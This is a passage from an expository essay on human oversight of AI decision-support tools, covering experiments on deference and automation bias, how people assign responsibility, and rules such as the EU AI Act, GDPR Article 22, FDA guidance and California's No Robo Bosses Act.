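The arguments about missing judgement assume that it is better for people to exercise judgement. But if the software is better than the person, the responsible choice may be to follow its recommendation. Lang and colleagues find it highly plausible that the more a medical AI outperforms people, the stronger the moral case for working with it or deferring to it. Giubilini imagines a doctor who relied on such a system and made a wrong diagnosis. If the patient demands an explanation, she can give what seems a good answer: she used a tool that was better at diagnosis than she was, because this was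 in the patient's interest.

Keeping a person involved can also make results worse. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 per cent of the time, a doctor 80 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases they disagree about 26 times. The tool is right in 18 of these and the doctor in 8. If she overrules the tool in 10 of the 26 at random, she will be right about 3 times and wrong about 7, and the number of correct answers falls from 90 to about 86. To improve on the tool, she has to be right in more than half of the cases where she overrules it. If she is right in 6 of the 10, the number rises to 92.

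Experiments suggest that people often fail to manage this. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined results from 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It did worse on decisions than on creating content, where there were signs of gains. The experiments dated from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved anything like current generative models.

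Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern. If his figures for the 85 per cent tool are taken at face value, then for every 26 times recruiters overruled it, they corrected 7 or 8 mistakes and introduced 18 or 19. GPT-4 alone also scored far higher on difficult diagnoses than physicians who had access to it.

In a more recent experiment, *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) varied how many choices people had. The 274 participants oversaw a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies, such as bad weather or a broken camera. After watching a video of each emergency, they saw six possible actions and had up to seven seconds to pick one or reject them all. A system that participants believed was AI had greyed out none, two, four or five of the actions as unsafe. In the first nine emergencies, it always left a correct action available. Participants with only one action left did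 better than everyone else, while those with two left did no better, as far as the researchers could detect, than those with all six. The support therefore helped only when it left people nothing to decide. This is partly because the researchers had made the support perfect, so leaving people a choice could only introduce mistakes.

Deferring to a real tool is not always best. In the Dane County bail trial, automatically following the recommendations would have led to more unnecessary demands for bail than the judge made. Whether to defer depends on the tool and the job, and someone who decides to defer after looking at the evidence has used their judgement in accepting the tool's recommendations. A doctor who follows a tool because her hospital has tested it against its own doctors can explain her decisions better than one who trusts her instincts.

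But the doctor also has to know what the tool is better at. Giubilini reads Lang and colleagues as objecting that she can't assume that using the most accurate system meets her duty of care, because we might ask whether that standard is adequate. Giubilini thinks they need to say what else she should do. If the answer is to spend more time with each patient, the responsibility may belong to the health system that decides how much time she gets.

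The radiologist's software strengthens their objection. About five of the 100 scans in the earlier example showed a bleed. The higher threshold flagged none of the scans and was right about 95 times, while the lower one flagged them all and was right about five times. But if a miss is as bad as 49 false alarms, the higher threshold's five misses are as bad as 245 false alarms, so it does much more harm than the lower threshold, which produced about 95 false alarms. A radiologist who deferred to the more accurate version would be making a mistake, and she could not detect it from any accuracy figure.

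Accuracy is therefore a good reason to defer on questions of fact where everyone agrees which errors matter most. It is a weaker reason to accept a definition of a high performer or a theory of the case. A tool might be better at those too, for example if a careful committee had chosen Susan's weights and she would have chosen worse ones. She could then responsibly adopt the committee's weights, but only because somebody had thought about them.

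### How people assign responsibility

Faas and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to learn how responsible people feel when the support system is wrong. In the tenth emergency, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that they, the system and its developer were responsible for the crash.

Participants with only one action available felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, who did not differ detectably from one another. Ratings of the developer's responsibility did not change with the number of actions. According to the paper's abstract, ratings of the system's responsibility did not change either, but the results include a significant difference between participants with one action and those with six.

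The researchers take some comfort from this because it suggests that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They also warn that designers might offer fake choices. Their own experiment shows how well fake choices could work. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, whether they had one action or six, yet those with a choice felt more responsible for it and gave higher ratings on questions that included whether they could have prevented it.

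People judging someone else's decision also respond to how much AI contributed to it. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, gave 300 adults aged 18 to 35 one of three versions of a story about a legal decision. In each, the decision gave too little weight to mitigating information and turned out to be inappropriate. In the first version, AI only found and organised documents, and a human reviewer assessed the evidence. In the second, AI recommended a decision that the reviewer could inspect, change or reject. In the third, AI did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly checked for obvious procedural errors before confirming the result. The table gives average ratings out of seven.

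| AI's part in the decision | Reviewer's responsibility | AI's responsibility | Reviewer's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised documents | 5.56 | 1.99 | 5.07 |
| Recommended a decision | 4.44 | 3.22 | 3.94 |
| Did most of the analysis | 3.87 | 4.76 | 3.32 |

The reviewer in the second version could still reject anything the AI proposed, but people rated her responsibility more than a point lower than that of the reviewer who worked from the documents. They also saw the decision as less her own. This resembles Zeiser's view that a person can be free to refuse and still not fully own a decision.

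The resemblance deserves little weight. Liu and Li changed several things at once between versions, including what the AI did and how much authority the reviewer had, so they can't tell which change moved the ratings. The stories described the reviewer's powers in much the same terms as the questions about control, so people may have repeated what they had read. The responsibility score averaged answers to questions about blame, legal responsibility and the duty to prevent mistakes, so people who thought the reviewer was answerable but not to blame would have ended up with a score somewhere in the middle.

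Even a perfect survey would not settle the philosophical question. Oimann and Tollon point out that if most people started to hold young children morally responsible, it would be absurd to conclude that young children were responsible. They distinguish theories on which people are responsible because they have certain capacities, such as control, from theories like Strawson's, on which responsibility depends on our reactions. On the first kind of theory, the ratings are at best a clue to who is responsible. They matter more on the second kind, but its proponents usually add that a reaction must be fitting, so the reactions of a majority are not enough to make someone responsible.

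Liu and Li's participants show why such a requirement is needed. In the third version of the story, they gave the AI more responsibility than the reviewer. On most accounts software can't be morally responsible, and it can't pay compensation. If the person in the story went to court over the decision, he would have to bring his case against a human being or an institution, and the reviewer who confirmed the decision would be an obvious first choice.

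## Rules and working methods meant to keep the judgement with people

Lawmakers have mostly responded to advisory tools by requiring a human reviewer. A law can give the reviewer the power to intervene or require her to exercise judgement. The second is much harder to enforce, because an inspector can check whether software has an override button but not whether the reviewer thought before deciding not to use it.

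### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets special requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used by employers, lenders and police forces. The current text of *Article 14*, published by the European Commission, requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Whoever oversees a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, especially if the system gives recommendations to people who make decisions.

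These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amendment in force since 27 July delayed them until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools. Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the date as 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices (*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*).

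If Susan, the recruiter, worked in the EU, Article 14 would help her a little. The vendor would have to tell her enough to understand the ranking's limitations, which might mean disclosing the weights, and she would have to be free to reject the ranking. But the article covers what she must be able to do, and she could confirm that she had all these abilities without using any of them. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment could reject every biased recommendation but mostly followed them.

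Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. They have to exercise judgement, but only about whether the system has found the right person. The police and border authorities don't have to follow the two-person rule where it is disproportionate under the law.

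Regulators will also have to decide what counts as effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that clear standards are still hard to set, both for this and for when an overseer understands a system well enough. Counting overrides would be a poor test, since the Italian and German professionals overrode fair advice as often as biased advice. An inspector could instead plant mistakes and count how many the overseers catch, as researchers did with mammograms. This would work for a wrong rating, but not for questions that have no correct answer to check against, such as how much experience should count in hiring.

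### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Article 22 allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

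In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for a bank to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the software proposes. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked the agency for her data, it gave her a score and a broad outline of its method. It refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, citing trade secrecy, and said that the lenders made the actual decisions.

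The court held that this did not settle the matter, because the word "decision" was broad enough to cover calculating how likely someone is to repay a loan. The calculation was automated, and the German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. So if a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision, and Article 22 applies to the agency.

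The court also considered who could explain the refusal. If only the lender had made a decision, the woman could not have demanded information about the score's logic from SCHUFA. She could have asked the lender, but lenders generally don't have that information. The court closed this gap in answerability by putting the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which does have it.

The judgment places no direct duty on loan officers, but unlike Article 14, it takes into account how people use their power to refuse. A score is more than advice if staff can override it but almost never do. A European insurer that disciplined staff for straying more than 1 per cent from a forecast, as UnitedHealth's subsidiary allegedly did, would struggle to argue that the forecast was only a guide.

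It is also hard to tell from results whether a person used their own judgement, because a loan officer who studies every file and agrees with almost every low score has the same record as one who accepts the scores without opening a file.

The GDPR also comes closer to the evaluative frame than Article 14 does, because it entitles someone subject to an automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A loan applicant who learned that a recent change of address had counted heavily against her could ask why it should count. But the information is for the applicant, and the loan officer may know no more than before.

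The judgment also doesn't deal with how low a score has to be before the bank refuses a loan. Suppose a bank earns €500 on each loan that a customer repays and loses €4,500 on each one that a customer doesn't. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 90 per cent, since 0.9 × €500 equals 0.1 × €4,500. A bank that also considered how a refusal affects a family with a broken boiler would lend at a somewhat lower chance of repayment. Even if the score were perfectly transparent, somebody at the bank would still have to choose a cut-off, or copy another bank's instead of choosing.

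### The FDA's test of independent review

American law gives makers of clinical software a reason to explain its recommendations to doctors. Since 2016, some decision-support software has been exempt from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the exemption, which has four criteria. One is that the maker intends health professionals to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify, so the radiologist's flag isn't exempt. A tool that suggests treatments based on a diagnosis, lab results and clinical guidelines might qualify.

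The FDA published new guidance in January 2026. According to *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript by the consultancy Innolitics, it recommends that makers describe in plain language which patients the software is for, what information it needs, how it reaches recommendations, what data they used to develop it and how well it did in tests. It also recommends that the software alert the doctor to anything missing or unexpected in the patient's data. This supports the doctor's authorship of the decision better than a right for patients to ask questions later, because the doctor gets the explanation before deciding.

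The FDA also considers whether the doctor has time to read the software's explanation, and it does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions allows independent review. For example, it does not intend to enforce the device rules against some software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble, but it will regulate similar software that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. The FDA reasons that automation bias increases when people have to act urgently. The pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* did not show the bias more often under time pressure, but a doctor with no time to read an explanation still can't review it. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

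The guidance also leaves software makers to judge when only one option is clinically appropriate. In those cases, the FDA will not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided it meets the other criteria. One of the FDA's examples is a tool that recommends either conservative treatment or a visit to a spinal surgeon for patients with chronic back pain. A patient who dreads surgery and another who can't work because of the pain might reasonably want different things, even if their records look the same. The doctor is supposed to review the recommendation, but the tool won't show her the alternative.

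The exemption depends on the software and what its maker intends, so the software remains exempt even if the doctor never opens the explanation. The FDA doesn't oversee exempt software as a device, so the doctor's review may be the main check on it, and possibly the only one.

### California's No Robo Bosses Act

California has gone further and made human review compulsory when employers discipline or fire workers. SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, forbids employers to rely solely on an automated system for these decisions. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) lists it as becoming law on 30 September 2026. While the bill was awaiting signature, its sponsor called it the first such law in the nation, in *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026 to Ensure Human Oversight* (2026), from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office.

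The law takes effect on 1 July 2027. If an employer relies primarily on a system's output, a person must corroborate the decision using the information behind the output or other evidence, such as personnel records or interviews with witnesses (National Law Review, *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*). If that person can't do so, or finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output. The employer must also tell the worker in writing that it relied primarily on a system and that a person corroborated the result.

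National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* gives an example in which software examines timecards and identifies an employee as chronically absent. A reviewer reads the employee's file and finds that he is on legally protected leave, so the employer can't use the software's finding to fire him.

This requires more than the power to intervene, because somebody has to look for evidence and stop the decision if there isn't any. But it is mostly a check on facts. Suppose the software flags anyone who misses six shifts in three months. The reviewer confirms that a worker missed six shifts and had no protected leave, and the employer fires him. The reviewer has done what the law requires, even if nobody at the company has considered whether six is too many or whether it should matter that he was looking after a sick child. The worker can ask for a description of his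 own data, but a list of six dates won't show who chose the limit.

Employers may also dispute whether they relied "primarily" on the software. An employer could say, as the trial judge did in *State v. Loomis*, that it would have made the same decision without the software. The law doesn't cover hiring, though a broader version that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2025 would have.

Newsom signed a separate medical law, AB 1979, which forbids hospitals and clinics from letting AI replace a licensed professional's judgement, according to PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human*. The law comes close to banning what Walton worries about, but if a doctor signed a draft in five seconds, it would be hard to prove that she had let the software replace her judgement rather than quickly agreed with it.

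### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules like these could make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise tools that governments perhaps shouldn't use at all. An agency can adopt a faulty tool on the grounds that a person will correct it, and when the person doesn't, the agency and the vendor can both blame her.

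In Loomis's case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep seeing COMPAS scores, provided they also saw warnings about the tool's flaws. The warnings made the scores more acceptable to the court but gave judges no way to correct the scores.

Green's claim about what people can do is less convincing as a general rule. Virginia's judges partly compensated for risk scores that disadvantaged young defendants, and Dane County's judge did better than the recommendations alone would have. People seem to oversee a tool reasonably well when they can see what it has done and have their own reason to disagree, but badly when the fault is in a weighting they can't see. In that case, a duty to oversee the tool gives false reassurance.

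Green would replace human oversight with what he calls institutional oversight. Before a government agency could adopt an algorithm for a decision, it would have to justify using one and show evidence that any human oversight it proposed would work. The public would then have to review and approve the justification through a democratic process.

This would put the question about aims to people with the time and authority to say no. An agency that wanted to use COMPAS in sentencing would have to explain why judges should see a forecast designed for planning treatment. If the agency answered that judges are free to ignore the forecast, it would need evidence that they do so when they should.

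The proposal would be slow, and a small county could not afford a trial like Dane County's for every tool. It also applies only to governments. Susan's company has no voters, though its board or a staff committee could do something similar. A public body can also approve a bad aim, or a good one that users then ignore. Jurisdictions that use the Public Safety Assessment already choose a formula to reflect their values, and Utah's judges departed from its recommendations in more than half of cases.

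Institutional oversight also can't settle choices in advance when they arise anew in each case, such as whether a brief should lead with a client's age or with a faulty forklift. For these choices, much depends on how the professional works with the tool.

### Deciding first, pausing and weighing evidence

A common suggestion is that people should form their own view before they see the software's. The mock jurors apparently approved of this, since they were kinder to a radiologist who had read a scan twice. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the idea in *Who Goes First?*, in which 19 veterinary radiologists looked for abnormalities on animal X-rays. Those who had to record a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful, and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed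 with it. Deciding first did not make them slower overall.

So the method made the readers more independent but not more discerning. It also does nothing about mistakes that the person and the software share. If a doctor is right 80 per cent of the time, a tool 90 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question in about 2 cases out of 100. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Rosenbacke and colleagues which found that clinicians tend to accept such agreement uncritically. The research estimated that this "false confirmation" leads to errors in 5 to 30 per cent of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Explanations of the AI's reasoning hardly helped.

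Software can also make people pause. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to make decisions about the nutritional content of meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to wait for its suggestion, some had to decide first and some had to ask to see it. As a group, these people followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw a suggestion and an explanation immediately. But participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard. An employer can therefore expect staff to complain most about the versions that work best. Even short waits add up, since a radiologist who waits 30 seconds for each of 60 scans a day loses half an hour.

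Tim Miller (2023) proposed a more thorough change in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* He thinks software should usually stop recommending an answer and then justifying it. Instead, the user should suggest possible answers, and the software should give the evidence for and against each one. He calls this evaluative AI. In the hiring system that left April out of its top three, Herbert would ask about April and see the evidence for and against her, without first learning that the system had rejected her.

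Miller's paper argues for the idea but doesn't test it. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) later tested a version of it in *Towards the New XAI*. They found that people who saw evidence for and against different answers were more accurate and relied less on the AI than people who saw a recommendation, but were slightly more likely to ignore the AI when it was right.

All of these methods mainly help catch errors. A radiologist who reads the scan before seeing the software's result is more likely to spot a bleed the software missed, but she won't learn what threshold it uses. Miller's method goes a little further, because the user decides which answers to consider. The warehouse worker's lawyer might ask for the best case for leading with the forklift, but she would have to think of it first. The software still determines what counts as evidence and how much weight it gets. If it reports that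 April's likely early departure counts heavily against her, Herbert has to ask for himself whether it should count at all.

### Setting the weights

People can set a tool's weights only if they know what weights they want, and few recruiters could say whether experience should count for 0.4 or 0.5. Susan could work out her own weights by comparing a few candidates before she opened the ranking. She already has A, who scores 9 for experience and 5 for skill, and B, who scores 5 and 8. Suppose she also reads the files of C, who scores 8 and 4, and D, who scores 4 and 6.

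| Comparison | First candidate's total | Second candidate's total | First candidate wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 + 4*w* | 8 − 3*w* | *w* is above 3/7 (0.43) |
| C and D | 4 + 4*w* | 6 − 2*w* | *w* is above 1/3 (0.33) |

If Susan prefers B to A and C to D, and is consistent, her own weight on experience is between 0.33 and 0.43, well below the tool's 0.6. She discovered this by comparing four files, and can now either change the tool's weight or consider whether it is better than her own. She might decide that she liked B because they shared a hobby. Until she has examined her reasons in this way, she has learned from the comparison only what she tends to prefer.

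A hospital could do the same with the radiologist's flag by asking its radiologists how many false alarms they would accept to find one more bleed. They would probably disagree, and a hospital can't easily run a different threshold for each of them. If it did, a patient's chance of a flag would depend on who was on duty. It makes more sense for the radiologists to agree on one threshold, with each giving up some authorship so that patients are treated equally.

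*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and that they did better as a result. This held even when they could modify the forecasts only slightly. A vendor could therefore please its customers with a slider that hardly changes anything, and they might feel responsible for a framing of the decision that is still almost entirely the vendor's.

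### Building the questions into the work

A tool for writing plans or briefs has no weights to adjust, but it can prompt people to consider certain questions. Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* with 800 people recruited online, who were not professional negotiators. Each had 15 minutes to read 15 documents, almost 7,000 words in all, and prepare for a negotiation with a militia member who controlled access to a refugee camp that urgently needed food.

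One group had no AI, and a second had a chatbot. A third had a chatbot and a finished AI analysis under headings that humanitarian negotiators use, such as what the two sides agree on and what each cannot concede. The fourth started with the same headings, but empty. The AI filled them in as participants discussed the case with it, and participants could accept or reject later changes.

Afterwards, everyone answered questions about the case, and an AI model scored the answers against lists that experienced negotiators wrote. People with AI covered about 4 percentage points more of the lists than people without it. Those with headings covered about 2 points more than those with only a chatbot. The group that started with empty headings covered about 3 points more than the group with the finished analysis, but this difference could be due to chance. They did find the preparation less effortful,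 rating it 6.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 6.55 for the other group.

Ma and colleagues also measured something close to authorship by asking participants whether the preparation felt like their own work, whether they felt responsible for its content and whether it reflected their own reasoning. People with AI scored lower than people without it, and those with headings scored lower than those with only a chatbot. Starting with empty headings made no detectable difference. Yet all four groups felt about equally in control of the process, with averages between 5.04 and 5.12 out of seven. People can apparently feel in control of the process and still feel that the result is less their own.

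The differences were small, and more than half of the people who started the study are missing from the results. Dropout also varied between the groups, so they may not have been fully comparable. Feeling ownership of a plan is also different from being its author, since a manager can feel very attached to a plan whose aim she never examined.

The headings mainly improved what they covered. People did not get better at foreseeing the risks of the deals they proposed, and they rarely asked the AI to verify or challenge its analysis. Ma and colleagues cite earlier research in which people overlooked whatever a decision aid left out. Whoever writes the headings therefore has a lot of influence over the result. If the furniture shop's planning tool had prompted the manager to say what the helpline was for, she might have thought of the late sofas. Prompts about only wages, call volumes and software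 would have made her more confident in a plan that ignored the late sofas.

### Accepting the output and recording the aims

Some tools make acceptance a separate step. After editing, the person confirms in a different place that the text should go out or that the ranking should be turned into rejection letters. The two withdrawn court orders might never have appeared if each judge's office had needed his own confirmation before issuing a draft. The step would have worked even if the judge had nothing to add, because he would have learned that a draft existed.

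A separate confirmation step does less for someone who already sees every draft. A doctor who signs a note in five seconds can add a second click in one more. If she also had to give a reason, and that took 20 seconds a message, answering 60 messages a day would take her another 20 minutes, which is more than many scribes save. She may also start to paste in the same reason each time. Nobody seems to have tested whether a separate step makes professionals think harder about what they accept.

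Recording who chose the aims takes much less work, because most aims rarely change. *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software* (Mao, Keung and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar, a table that software designers fill in before they build a system. It lists what the system does, which people are involved, where responsibility might be unclear and what oversight is therefore necessary. Experts rated requirements written with this method higher than those written with a standard method on six of seven measures. Most participants were students, and no company has tried the method on a real project.

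Their table records who should oversee what, which is useful when many people are involved, but a record of aims would need more. For the radiologist's software, it could state who set the threshold and when. It could also list the thresholds they compared, such as 0.02 and 0.10, with the missed bleeds and false alarms they expected from each, and give their reason for choosing one. This might take a committee an afternoon, and the choice affects thousands of scans. A radiologist could then tell a patient why the software had not flagged his scan, and could object if she thought the committee was wrong.

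People can fill in such a record carelessly, or write the reasons after the decision. Requiring a date and a list of rejected alternatives makes this harder. Even a careless record has some use. If the hospital kept the vendor's default and left the space for alternatives blank, the next reader would know that nobody had compared any.
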